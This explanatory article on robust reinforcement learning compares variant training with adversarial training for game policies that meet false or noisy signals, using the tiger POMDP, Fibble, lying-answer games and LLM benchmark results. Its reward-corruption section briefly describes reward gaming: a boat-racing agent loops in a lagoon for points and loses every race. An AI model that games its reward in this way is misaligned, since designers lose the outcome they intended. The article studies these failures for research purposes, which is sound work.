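# Do game policies trained on honest feedback cope with deceptive or noisy environments? Training on deceptive variants compared with adversarial training

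## How a game policy learns and how its signals can mislead it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and over many rounds shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Researchers have used the method to train agents for board games, video games and simulated robots, and more recently to train language models. Training produces a policy, which is a rule for choosing the agent's next action based on what it has observed. The policy is usually a neural network.

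Game policies are usually trained on truthful signals. The screen shows the real position, the score rises for moves that help, and any hints are correct. A policy trained this way, called a clean-trained policy here, may later meet a faulty sensor, a false hint or an opponent who bluffs. Robust reinforcement learning is the field that tries to keep policies working in such conditions, and it offers three main remedies. Variant training exposes the policy to many noisy or deceptive variants of the task. Adversarial training pits it against an adversary that searches for the most damaging error. The third remedy is to give the policy a memory, so that it can infer from earlier play that a signal is false. Most of the terms needed to compare these remedies can be defined using a small game.

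### A game with an unreliable clue

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a game with a tiger behind one of two closed doors and a prize behind the other. The player gains 10 points for opening the prize door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. The player can also listen, losing 1 point each time, and hears the growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Once the player opens a door, the game resets and the tiger goes behind a random door.

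The tiger's position is the state of the game. The growl is an observation: evidence about the state, but not the state itself. The player has three actions (open left, open right, listen), and each brings a reward. The return adds up the rewards over time, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

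Because the player never sees the state, the game is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. A POMDP has six parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $T$ (how actions change the state), a reward function $R$, a set of observations $\Omega$, and an observation function $O$, which gives the probability of each observation in each state. In the tiger game, the 85% probability is part of $O$.

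A player who knows all six parts can keep a running probability for each state, called a belief. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the old belief $b$ becomes

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

Starting from even odds, one growl on the left raises the probability of a tiger on the left to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.97. If $b$ is that probability, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of $10b - 100(1-b)$. This exceeds the −1 for listening only when $b$ is above 0.9, so one growl is not enough. In the best long-run policy that Kaelbling and colleagues derive, the player keeps listening until one side has two more growls than the other. If the growl is right only 65% of the time, the required difference rises to five.

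A neural network policy usually contains no such formula. It receives the latest observation, or the history of observations and actions, and training adjusts its weights until its actions earn a good return. But it has a similar limitation, because a rule such as "wait for a lead of two" suits only the kind of growls it was trained on.

The tiger game shows how much this can matter. When growls are right 85% of the time, the lead-of-two rule opens the wrong door in about 3% of rounds and scores roughly 4 points a round after the deductions for listening. If someone reroutes the sound so that it always comes from the wrong side, the same rule collects two growls, opens the tiger's door and scores −102 every round. Yet the growl is now more informative, because a signal that is always wrong reveals the tiger's location with certainty. A policy built for the rerouted sound would listen once,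 open the door that the growl came from, and score 9.

### Where and when a signal goes wrong

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test tasks mostly from simulated robotics, sorts disturbances by where they enter the loop between agent and environment. The policy receives an altered state $\tilde{s}_t = D_s(s_t)$ and an altered reward $\tilde{r}_t = D_r(r_t)$ in place of the true ones, and its chosen action $a_t$ takes effect as $\tilde{a}_t = D_a(a_t)$. The environment itself can also change. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark of simulated piano-playing hands, also separates disturbed signals (observations, actions, rewards) from disturbed physics (gravity, friction, the starting pose of the hands). Some disturbances, such as a slippery piano key, make the task harder without giving the policy false information.

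Four sources of false information matter in games: observations, rewards, messages or labels, and opponents. The simplest case is a false observation, such as a sensor misreporting a position. Rewards can also be false. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) cites an agent in a boat-racing game that got a high observed reward by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, but lost every race.

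Messages and labels, such as a clue in a guessing game or the name of a tool, describe the situation in words. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models that call software tools. Tool calling is not a game, but it has the same POMDP structure. Typos and paraphrases lowered accuracy by less than 5%, while misleading or ambiguous information about which tool to choose lowered it by roughly 40%. The comparison is loose because the two groups of changes differ in more than their truthfulness, but it fits the idea that false labels do more harm than untidy ones.

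An opponent's moves are part of what a policy observes, so an attacker can mislead the policy without tampering with a sensor. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes how an attacker can train an opponent against a fixed policy until the opponent's ordinary, legal behaviour produces observations that the policy handles badly.

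The effect of a false signal depends on when it appears as well as where. During training, rewards change the policy's weights, so the policy can learn a bad habit from a false reward and keep it after the rewards become accurate again. Once training stops, a false reward has no effect on a policy that does not take reward as an input. False observations can do damage at either time. During training, the policy may learn from them how far to rely on a cue, but it may also learn the wrong thing about that cue. If they appear only after training, the policy must respond with the weights it already has. Xu and colleagues separate training-time attacks, which corrupt what the policy learns, from test-time attacks, which steer a trained policy into a bad action or a state the attacker has chosen.

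### Noise, fixed lies and adversaries

Random noise is error that does not depend on what would hurt the agent. Gu and colleagues model it by adding a random number to the true state, such as one drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$. When $\mu$ is zero, the errors tend to cancel over repeated readings, so a policy with memory can average them away, but a nonzero $\mu$ adds a constant bias that averaging does not remove.

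That bias is the simplest form of systematically false feedback. Everitt and colleagues note that most learning methods tolerate a noisy reward, but a corrupted reward is harder to handle because it may differ from the true reward even on average. They also prove that no policy can overcome this problem in general. For any game with true rewards between 0 and 1 and any pattern of corruption, there is a mirror game in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards in both games. A policy that earns a true total of $G$ over $t$ steps of the first game earns $t-G$ in the second, so no policy can do well in both. In the worst case, any policy falls short of the best possible one by at least half as much as the worst policy does.

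So robustness always depends on an assumption about how signals go wrong. Everitt and colleagues assume that some states have trustworthy rewards and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt. Researchers who study errors in observations more often assume that each error is small. For a guessing game, we might assume that a known share of the clues is false.

Unlike a fixed lie, an adversary responds to the policy. Gu and colleagues model this as a two-player zero-sum game in which the adversary may replace the true state with any fake state from a prescribed set around it. The tiger game shows why the placement of errors matters. Suppose the growls are accurate, except that an adversary may reverse two of them in each round. If the player uses the lead-of-two rule, the adversary reverses the first two growls and the player meets the tiger every time. With random errors in 15%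 of growls, the player met the tiger in only 3% of rounds. Waiting for a lead of three defeats this adversary, but each round then takes seven growls and earns 3. Even without interference, the more cautious rule earns 7 a round, compared with 8 for the old one.

A policy can also learn to exploit growls that are always false by opening the door they come from. This fails against an adversary, which can leave the growls unaltered.

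### Three training objectives

Let $c$ stand for one variant of the game, with its own rule for how signals relate to the truth, and let $c_0$ be the clean version. Write $J(\pi, c)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in variant $c$. Where signals may be false, $J$ has to count the true reward. Ordinary training looks only at the clean game:

$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi, c_0)$$

Variant training uses a distribution $p(c)$ over variants and maximises the average:

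$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\big[J(\pi, c)\big]$$

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets out this objective for any family of related tasks, such as the levels of a video game. The variant stays fixed during an episode and changes between episodes. The best-known form of variant training is domain randomization, which comes from robotics. The designer draws textures, masses, friction or sensor noise from a broad range, hoping that it includes the real conditions.

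Adversarial training aims at the worst case over a perturbation set $\mathcal{C}$, the set of changes that the adversary may make:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \; J(\pi, c)$$

*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a library and benchmark of robust learning methods, gives the classical version, in which the set contains different laws for how the environment moves from state to state. Xu and colleagues write the same max-min problem for uncertain observations, actions and rewards. They note that the problem is NP-hard for a completely general set, meaning nobody knows an efficient method for every case. In practice, researchers often train a second learner as the adversary, and the quality of the result depends on how good that adversary becomes.

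### Trust the cue or play safe

A one-move game makes the difference between the objectives concrete. The policy receives a cue and can either trust it or play safe. Trusting pays 10 if the cue is true and −20 if it is false, and playing safe always pays 1. If the cue is false with probability $p$, trusting pays on average

$$10(1-p) - 20p = 10 - 30p$$

This is more than 1 whenever $p$ is below 0.3.

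| Probability that the cue is false | Average return from trusting | Return from playing safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −5 | 1 |
| 1 | −20 | 1 |

Clean training happens at $p = 0$, where playing safe never earns a higher reward than following the cue. The policy therefore learns to follow the cue.

In variant training, whether the policy learns to trust the cue depends on how the designer distributes the lie rate $p$. Average return is linear in $p$, so only the mean lie rate matters for a policy that cannot tell the variants apart. If the designer draws $p$ evenly between 0 and 0.4, the mean is 0.2, trusting the cue returns 4 on average, and the policy learns to trust it. If the range is 0 to 1, trusting returns −5 on average and the policy learns to play safe. If the cue is always false, a policy that has learned to trust it scores −20 a round,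 21 points below the safe action.

If the perturbation set allows the cue to be false every time, the worst case is −20 for trusting it and 1 for playing safe. Training on the worst case therefore favors the safe action. This protects the policy well against false cues but lowers its average reward when they are rare. At $p = 0.1$, the policy earns 1, while trusting the cue would earn 7 on average.

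Worst-case training does not always produce overly cautious policies. Suppose the adversary can choose any lie rate up to 0.2. The worst case for trusting the cue is then $10 - 30 \times 0.2 = 4$, so the worst-case policy trusts it too. Xu and colleagues describe a general version of this compromise, distributionally robust training, which guards against the worst *distribution* of conditions within a set instead of the worst single condition. It tends to give less cautious policies. Much of the difference between average-case and worst-case training depends on which conditions the designer allows.

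The one-move game leaves out memory. Over a hundred rounds with feedback, a policy could follow the cue at first, count how often it is false, and then change its strategy. All three objectives allow this if the policy takes its history as an input.

### Testing without further training

To find out how a policy copes with deception, researchers run a zero-shot test, in which they freeze the policy's weights and put it into conditions it did not meet in training. Kirk and colleagues define this test with two sets of variants, one for training and one for testing. In Procgen, a suite of video games with computer-generated levels, the standard procedure is to train on 200 levels and test on the full range of levels, of which the training levels are a random sample. A harder kind of test uses variants from outside the training distribution. For example, a policy trained with lie rates up to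 20% may be tested with a cue that is always false.

A zero-shot test keeps the policy's weights frozen, without retraining on the new conditions, but the policy's behaviour can still change. The definition allows it to use everything it has observed so far in the episode, so a policy that stops relying on a cue after three bad rounds still counts as zero-shot.

The robustness gap is the drop in performance from clean to perturbed conditions, measured as the return in the first minus the return in the second. It is a poor measure on its own. In the one-move game at $p = 0.1$, the policy that trusts has a gap of $10 - 7 = 3$ and the policy that plays safe has a gap of zero, yet trusting earns seven times as much in the perturbed conditions. Kirk and colleagues give the same warning about the closely related gap between training and test performance. A policy that acts at random is likely to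 show no gap, and a method can shrink the gap just by doing worse in training. They recommend judging methods first by test performance and using the gap as a secondary figure.

The clean score should be reported alongside both, because it shows how much the protection lowers the score when there is no perturbation. The strength of the perturbation also matters, because at $p = 1$ the trusting policy's gap is 30, not 3. To account for this, Chen and colleagues freeze each trained policy and test it on a shared grid of disturbances at several strengths, with five training runs per method and 20 test episodes per condition.

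## Guessing games in which the clues lie

The word game Wordle gives true clues, and several variants mix in false ones. The secret words and the way of guessing stay the same, so these variants are a simple way to see how false feedback affects a good strategy.

In Wordle, the player has six attempts to find a secret five-letter word. After each guess, the player sees a coloured tile for each letter. A green tile means the letter is in the right place, a yellow tile means it belongs elsewhere in the word, and a grey tile means the word does not contain it. *Wordle is NP-hard* (2022) defines a feasible word as one that could still be the secret given all the clues so far. A good player keeps a list of feasible words and chooses guesses that shorten it quickly. As long as the clues are honest, the secret word stays on the list.

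Fibble is a version of Wordle in which exactly one of the five tiles in every row shows a false colour. Language models play it every day on the website *FIBBLE Arena for LLMs*, where players get eight guesses, two more than in Wordle. In *Lirdle* (2023), a similar game, the program colours one square wrongly in each row of feedback, but it is not an adversary because it picks the square at random.

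### One false tile

Suppose the secret is CRANE and the first guess is TRACE. The honest clue is grey, green, green, yellow, green, because there is no T, the letters R, A and E are in the right places, and C belongs somewhere else. In Fibble, one of these tiles has to be false. If the fourth tile falsely shows grey, the player sees grey, green, green, grey, green.

A Wordle player concludes that the secret word has no C and crosses out CRANE. GRAPE, BRAVE and FRAME still fit the clues, so the player has no reason yet to suspect a mistake.

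The right rule for Fibble compares the clue on the screen with the honest clue TRACE would have received if a given dictionary word were the secret. The word remains a candidate only if the two clues differ in exactly one tile.

| Word | Honest clue for TRACE if this word is the secret | Tiles that differ from the shown clue | Wordle rule | Fibble rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAPE | grey, green, green, grey, green | 0 | keep | drop |
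| CRANE | grey, green, green, yellow, green | 1 | drop | keep |
| GRACE | grey, green, green, green, green | 1 | drop | keep |
| SHARE | grey, yellow, green, grey, green | 1 | drop | keep |
| BRAIN | grey, green, green, grey, grey | 1 | drop | keep |
| CRATE | yellow, green, green, yellow, green | 2 | drop | drop |

GRAPE fits the shown clue perfectly, so the Wordle rule keeps it, but the Fibble rule drops it because every Fibble clue contains a lie. The two rules therefore never keep the same word, and a player who sticks to the Wordle list can win only with a lucky first guess.

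Any of the five tiles could be the false one, and its true colour could be either of the two colours not shown. Each row could therefore come from up to ten different honest clues, although some of these may match no word.

A second guess shortens the list of candidates. Suppose the player tries BRAIN, for which the honest clue is grey, green, green, grey, yellow, and the game falsely shows the R as grey. If the secret word were CRANE, the honest clue would again differ from the one shown in exactly one tile, so CRANE stays on the list. GRACE and SHARE now differ in two tiles and drop out. PRANK differs in one tile in each row, so it also stays, and the player needs further guesses to separate it from CRANE.

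Knowing exactly how the clues go wrong helps a player. A player who only tolerates errors might rank words by their total number of mismatched tiles. After these two rows, PLANE has one mismatch and CRANE has two, so this player would prefer PLANE. The Fibble rule excludes PLANE because it fits the second row perfectly. With more rows the tolerant player would probably recover, because most wrong words collect mismatches faster than the secret does, but this would take extra guesses.

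The Wordle player may also get contradictory clues. If the second guess is GRAPE and the false tile is the A, the second row shows that the secret has no A, while the first row shows an A in the middle. No word fits both, so the list of possible words is empty, which is good evidence that a clue was false. But this never happens in honest Wordle, so a policy trained only on the honest game gets no practice in responding to it.

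### Lost information and wrong decisions

A player can fail because the clues contain too little information, or because the player uses them badly. Information theory gives a way to tell these apart. An honest yes/no answer carries at most one bit of information. If each answer is false with probability $p$, independently of the others, the most it can carry is

$$1 - H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

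| Probability that an answer is false | Most information per answer, in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 |

By this measure, the growl in the tiger game carries 0.39 bits when it is right 85% of the time and 0.07 bits when it is right 65% of the time.

A player looking for one number among a million needs only 20 yes/no questions if every answer is honest, because $2^{20}$ is just over a million. If 10% of answers are false, each answer carries less information, and a player who wants to be nearly certain needs at least about 38 questions on average. A player who asks only 20 questions and believes every answer finds the number just 12% of the time, because all 20 answers have to be true.

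Answers that are always false carry as much information as true ones, as with the rerouted growl in the tiger game. A player who knows they are false still needs only 20 questions, so a player who believes them fails only because of the decision rule. At $p = 0.5$, no decision rule can help because the answers are unrelated to the truth.

The Rényi-Ulam game, after the mathematicians Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam, limits the number of lies instead of their probability. One player thinks of a number and may lie at most once, and the other asks yes/no questions. A counting argument gives the minimum number of questions. With $q$ questions, the answerer can be honest throughout or lie at any one of the $q$ questions, so each secret number can produce $q+1$ different strings of answers. Two numbers must never produce the same string, or the questioner could not tell them apart. Only $2^q$ strings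 exist, so for $N$ numbers

$$N(q+1) \le 2^q$$

For a million numbers, 24 questions would require 25 million answer strings, but only 16.8 million exist. With 25 questions, 26 million are required and 33.6 million exist, so the questioner needs at least 25 questions.

An error-correcting code of the kind Richard Hamming invented shows that 25 questions are also enough. The questioner writes the numbers in binary and asks for each of the 20 digits, then makes five checks by asking whether a chosen group of digits contains an odd number of ones. Each digit belongs to a different combination of at least two groups, and five groups allow 26 such combinations, enough for the 20 digits. A lie about a digit makes only the checks on that digit's groups fail, and a lie about a check makes only that check fail. Either way, the questioner can identify the false answer and correct it.

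So a player who plans for one possible lie needs five extra questions. A cruder method, asking every question twice and a third time when the two answers disagree, can take 41 questions. A player who asks 20 questions and trusts the answers will get the wrong number if one of them is a lie.

The same counting works for Fibble. A row of five tiles has $3^5 = 243$ possible colour patterns, and for any secret and guess the game can show ten of them. Wordle's original answer list had 2,315 words. To identify the secret for certain after $n$ rows, the player needs $2315 \times 10^n \le 243^n$, so Fibble takes at least three rows, compared with at least two for honest Wordle. Real games take longer because actual guesses do not divide the list evenly, but Fibble's eight guesses leave a fair amount of room. The Wordle player in the example fails because of the rule it uses to read clues.

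When $L$ of the five tiles in a row are false, the clue shown could have come from any of $\binom{5}{L}2^L$ honest clues.

| False tiles per row | Possible honest clues behind a shown clue | Minimum rows to identify one of 2,315 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 40 | 5 |
| 3 | 80 | 7 |
| 4 | 80 | 7 |
| 5 | 32 | 4 |

Five false tiles are less damaging than three or four, because the player knows that every tile is false. But they are still worse than honest clues, since a false grey tile could be green or yellow, whereas a false "yes" in a yes-or-no game can only mean "no".

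### Language models playing Fibble

*FIBBLE Arena for LLMs* reports that win rates fall sharply from Wordle to Fibble, even with the two extra guesses. It attributes this to most models settling on an interpretation of the early clues and failing to revise it. It says OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 have largely solved Wordle but still struggle with Fibble. The explanation doesn't include win rates, so the size of the drop is unknown. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so its difficulties are poor evidence about models released a year later.

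Some models seem to have learned to handle one false tile per row by careful cross-checking, but they tend to collapse when there are two, according to *FIBBLE2 Arena for LLMs*, the companion page for the two-lie game. *FIBBLE4 Arena for LLMs* reports that such models collapse completely with four false tiles. That page counts five hypotheses per row, one for each tile that might be honest, but there are 80 once the possible colours of the false tiles are included. Some of the extra difficulty therefore comes from lost information, which better reasoning would not restore.

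The Arena's explanation for the difficulty of one false tile is that the lie could be in any of five positions in each row, which makes 390,625 combinations over eight rows. However, a player can avoid going through these combinations by checking each of the 2,315 words against the eight rows. This takes 18,520 comparisons, the same number as in honest Wordle, and a short program could do it immediately. A language model that reasons in text is unlikely to check the whole dictionary in either game. In Wordle it can instead fix the green letters and look for a word that fits around them, but this shortcut is unsafe in Fibble because no single tile is certain. The loss of this shortcut may explain the difficulty better than the number of combinations does.

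Spelling can also cause language models to fail at word games. They process text in chunks that often contain several letters, so they lack direct access to each letter's position. *WORDLE Arena for LLMs* attributes many early failures at honest Wordle to this, and reports that reasoning models largely overcome this problem by spelling words out before they answer. Any test of deception in word games should therefore compare the same model on honest and false clues.

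Even then, a language model is not quite equivalent to a policy trained only on honest feedback, because its training data includes a great deal of text about lies and puzzles, and it can follow new rules in its instructions. A network trained only on Wordle clues has neither advantage.

*Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) describes a Wordle player trained on 214,930 human games collected from Twitter, and *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) includes Wordle among several tasks for a language-model agent. But no published experiment appears to have trained a player on Wordle and then tested it on Fibble.

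The worked example suggests that a player who follows the Wordle rule strictly would almost always lose. A trained network might do somewhat better, because it may follow the rule only loosely. The 2022 player can produce any string of five letters, including words that the clues exclude, so it could guess the secret by chance. The clean score would matter as well as the robustness gap, because *An Exact Solution to Wordle*, which solves the honest game by dynamic programming, reports that earlier reinforcement learning fell short of near-optimal play even with honest clues.

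### A balance scale with false readings

*Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a puzzle much like the Rényi-Ulam game. The player must find a heavy coin among 100, using a balance scale that gives one false answer in every ten weighings. The puzzle is part of ORACLE, a benchmark of 96 hidden systems that a language model must work out from the answers to its questions.

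Yin and colleagues estimate that the coin puzzle needs at least 10 or 11 weighings. Their formula treats each weighing as a yes/no answer, but the minimum would be lower if the scale could also balance. On their estimate, a model limited to ten weighings could fail despite perfect reasoning, while a failure with twenty would be stronger evidence of a poor strategy.

They tested 19 models in July and August 2025. The table gives results for the whole class of interactive puzzles, which also includes honest games such as Wordle and Quordle (four Wordle games at once), so the scores do not isolate how well models handle the false weighings.

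| Player | Puzzles | 10 questions, 1 attempt at the answer | 20 questions, 2 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Easy | 100% | 100% |
| People | Hard | 100% | 100% |
| Best model | Easy | 83% | 98% |
| Best model | Hard | 36% | 67% |

In a further test with 30 questions and two attempts, OpenAI's o3 solved 81% of the hard puzzles and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 64%. More questions seem to help, though the second attempt accounts for some of the gain. The human scores warrant some caution because the participants were students of mathematics, physics and computer science. Yin and colleagues also estimate elsewhere that people need about 15 turns for Quordle, which is hard to reconcile with a perfect score on all the hard puzzles after ten turns.

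Catching a false weighing also requires good follow-up questions, because the player has to recheck doubtful answers. Yin and colleagues tested whether models adapt their questions to earlier answers, using hidden circuits and ciphers with honest feedback. Three models scored nearly the same whether they received each answer immediately or only after choosing all their questions, which suggests that they made little use of early answers when choosing later questions. An instruction to reflect on earlier feedback had mixed effects: o3's score fell from 64% to 58% on the easier circuits and rose from 26% to 33% on the easier ciphers.

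Extended reasoning before each answer made a clearer difference, raising scores on the hard puzzles by 31 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 25 for Claude Sonnet 4. So at least part of the weakness came from the models reasoning too little about the answers they were given, and newer models may well do better.

Models struggled with randomness even without any lies. One opponent in the benchmark played rock or scissors with equal probability. A player who always chooses rock never loses to it and wins half the rounds. Almost all the models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to beat this opponent after two practice games.

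### Noisy hints and noisy sensors

Random errors call for a different response from Fibble's single false tile. Gürsun (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Multi-Turn LLM Agents via Behavioral Guidance*, used a game called Guess My Number, in which the secret lies between 0 and 10,000. After each guess, the player receives a hint about how far away the secret is. The hint contains an error that shrinks with each turn $t$:

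$$\text{noise} = 1000 \times 0.2^t$$

This gives 200 on the first turn, 40 on the second, 8 on the third and almost nothing after the fifth. The player has 15 turns and earns $100/t$ points for a correct guess on turn $t$, so waiting for an accurate hint reduces the points available.

Keeping only the answers that agree with every clue, as in Wordle, fails here too. If the secret is 4,000 and the first guess is 5,000, the true distance is 1,000, but an error of 200 could turn the hint into 1,200. A player who takes this literally keeps only 3,800 and 6,200 and rules out the secret. The better rule is to treat early hints as rough and give later ones more weight. The player learns from the game's instructions that the noise shrinks, but isn't given the formula.

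Gürsun tested GPT-4.1-mini, a model without extended reasoning, with and without a framework that reviews past games and stores useful if-then rules without retraining the model. Each version played 30 sets of 20 games. The version with the framework consistently scored higher, even when the plain model received examples of successful games.

The framework also improved play in honest Wordle. If the model proposes a word that conflicts with an earlier clue, a program replaces it with one that satisfies all the clues. This safeguard would backfire in Fibble, where each row has one false tile, because the program would rule out the secret word after the first guess.

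Noise can also affect what a player sees on a map. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tested language models in a grid where they had to collect three keys and leave through a door. The model saw the five-by-five block of cells around it, and the game misreported some of them. The noise level varied between 0 and 0.2 from game to game. Moves sometimes failed, hazards spread, and the rules of movement changed during play. Each model played 50 games at each grid size with all these difficulties switched on.

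| Model | 6×6 grid | 8×8 grid | 10×10 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

No model won more than half its games. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka point out that the ranking changes with the size of the grid, but much of this variation could be chance. With 50 games, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the top two models on each of the two smaller grids are one game apart.

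The table does not show how much of the difficulty comes from noise. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also varied one factor at a time with the others switched off. But they used only five games for each setting, so a single win or loss changes the success rate by 20 percentage points.

The design also limits how well a model can correct a misread cell. At the average noise level of 0.1, two or three of the 25 visible cells would be wrong. If the errors change from one look to the next, a player could find many of them by comparing successive views. But the model receives only its current view, a short list of past actions, and a log of notable events with three-by-three views, so it can recheck only part of what it saw before.

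## Rewards and cues that mislead a policy during training

In Fibble and the coin puzzle, the false clues reach a player that has already learned how to play. Signals can also mislead a policy while it is still learning, even when they are accurate. Accurate rewards can draw the policy into a poor strategy, and if a cue is always right in training, the policy can learn to rely on it and be misled later.

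### Accurate rewards that lead the wrong way

A deceptive game gives accurate rewards that still steer a learner away from the best strategy. In *"Superstition" in the Network*, Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019) tested agents on four such games in GVGAI (General Video Game AI), a framework with more than 150 small arcade games. They trained the agents with advantage actor-critic (A2C), a popular learning algorithm from 2016.

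The simplest game, DeceptiCoins, offers two paths to the exit. One has a few gold coins close to the start, and the other has more coins further away. Once the agent enters a path, it cannot turn back.

Suppose the near path gives a reward of 2 and the far path gives 4, but an untrained agent that heads for the far coins reaches them only one time in ten. Heading for them then earns 0.4 on average, so training shifts the policy towards the near path. Once the agent tries the far path in only 1% of games, it reaches the far coins in about one game in a thousand. Longer training may not help, because the agent now gets almost none of the experience that would correct the policy.

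The other games mislead the agent in different ways. In Flower, seeds worth nothing grow into flowers worth 10 points, so the agent should wait before picking them. In WaferThinMints, each of the first nine mints adds a point, but the tenth kills the agent and deducts 20 points. In Invest, the agent gives points to a banker and gets more back later.

Bontrager and colleagues trained five A2C agents on each game or level and compared them with six planning agents. A planner needs no training because it looks ahead with a simulator of the game, but it had only 40 milliseconds per move. The table gives average scores over about 150 plays.

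| Game | Trap | A2C | Best planner | Worst planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins, level 1 | A small reward closes off a larger one | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| DeceptiCoins, level 2 | The same, on a larger map | 3.79 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| DeceptiCoins, level 3 | The same, on the largest map | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.23 |
| Flower | Waiting makes the reward grow | 228.86 | 604.99 | 6.83 |
| WaferThinMints | A good action becomes a bad one | −6.21 | 8.75 | −5.15 |
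| Invest | The reward comes long after the cost | 69.6 | 190.12 | 1.0 |

A2C clearly solved only the first level of DeceptiCoins. The paper's results section also describes optimal play on level 2, but its conclusion lists only one level as solved, and the average of 3.79 suggests that play was suboptimal in some games. On level 3, the agents settled for the near path.

In Flower, the agents' scores rose while they were learning where the flowers were, then dropped once they could go around them all so fast that the flowers had no time to grow.

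Invest produced the strangest behaviour. A2C judges an action by comparing what followed with what it expected. With the default setting used here, it adds up five rewards and then relies on an estimate $V$ of everything that comes later:

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^4 r_{t+4} + \gamma^5 V(s_{t+5}) - V(s_t)$$

If the advantage $A_t$ is positive, the action becomes more likely. The quickest banker takes 3 points and returns 5 after 30 ticks of the game clock, so the five rewards after an investment include the loss but not the repayment. Until the value estimate $V$ reflects the repayment, investing appears to lose points. Early in training, the agents stopped using the three bankers one after another.

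They later went back to the quickest banker, but after investing they ran to a far corner, waited there for the money, and ran back to invest again. The corner has no effect on the payment, and waiting beside the banker would have been faster. Bontrager and colleagues compare this with the "superstitions" of pigeons that the psychologist B. F. Skinner fed at fixed intervals. The run takes about as long as the repayment, so the agent's position probably let $V$ predict when the money would arrive. The agents never went back to the banker who turns 7 points into 15 after 60 ticks, which is twice as much profit per tick as the quickest banker gives.

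Planners fell into some of the same traps, so the problem isn't limited to learning from rewards. The experiment is weak evidence of how a modern algorithm would do. Bontrager and colleagues used default settings, the WaferThinMints agents were still improving when training ended, and the paper notes that newer methods might solve these games. But the traps aren't specific to A2C, because any method that collects its own experience can stop trying the better strategy too early.

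### Rewards that are false in particular places

More exploration would help in DeceptiCoins, because the far coins pay what they appear to pay. It is less useful when the rewards themselves are false. Everitt and colleagues describe this case with a corrupt reward MDP. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a POMDP in which the agent can see the true state. They add a corruption function $C_s$, which turns the true reward $\dot{R}(s)$ of a state into the reward that the agent observes:

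$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s\big(\dot{R}(s)\big)$$

In the boat race, $C_s$ inflates the reward in the lagoon and leaves it unchanged on the rest of the course. The agent trains on $\hat{R}$, while the designer cares about $\dot{R}$. (False rewards can also harm a policy with frozen weights if it adapts to rewards within an episode, but that is a separate problem.)

The mirror-game argument showed that no policy can cope with every possible pattern of corruption. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. The robot could treat the shower reward as false and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes could be the false one, and the robot can't determine which is false from the rewards alone.

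Corrupt rewards can still cause large losses when they are rare. Everitt and colleagues consider a much easier class of games, in which the agent can move freely, stay wherever it likes, and choose from plenty of good states, and at most two states have false rewards. In the worst case, an agent that maximises the observed reward and one that treats it only as evidence about the true reward both lose $1 - 1/n$ per step compared with the best policy. Here rewards run from 0 to 1 and $n$ is the number of states that could be corrupt, so with 100 such states the loss is 0.99.

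The second agent's failure is more surprising, because it knows that rewards may be false. Suppose it visits every state and decides that state 6 is probably the best. There is another game with the same observed rewards in which state 6 is truly the worst and a state that looked poor is truly the best. The agent can't tell the two games apart, so it makes the same choice in both. Visiting state 6 again doesn't help, because the observed reward is the same every time.

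Unlike the lies in the Rényi-Ulam game, which the questioner could expose by asking again, a false reward is tied to a particular place, and the agent can learn that place's reward only by going there.

One remedy is to give the agent information about a state while it is in another state. For example, suppose a game has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. The agent observes 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. The table compares an agent that sees only the reward of its current state with one that gets a report on both states wherever it is.

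| Type of feedback | Report from state 1 | Report from state 2 | True rewards that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state only | 0, unknown | unknown, 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| Both states | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | (0, 1) |

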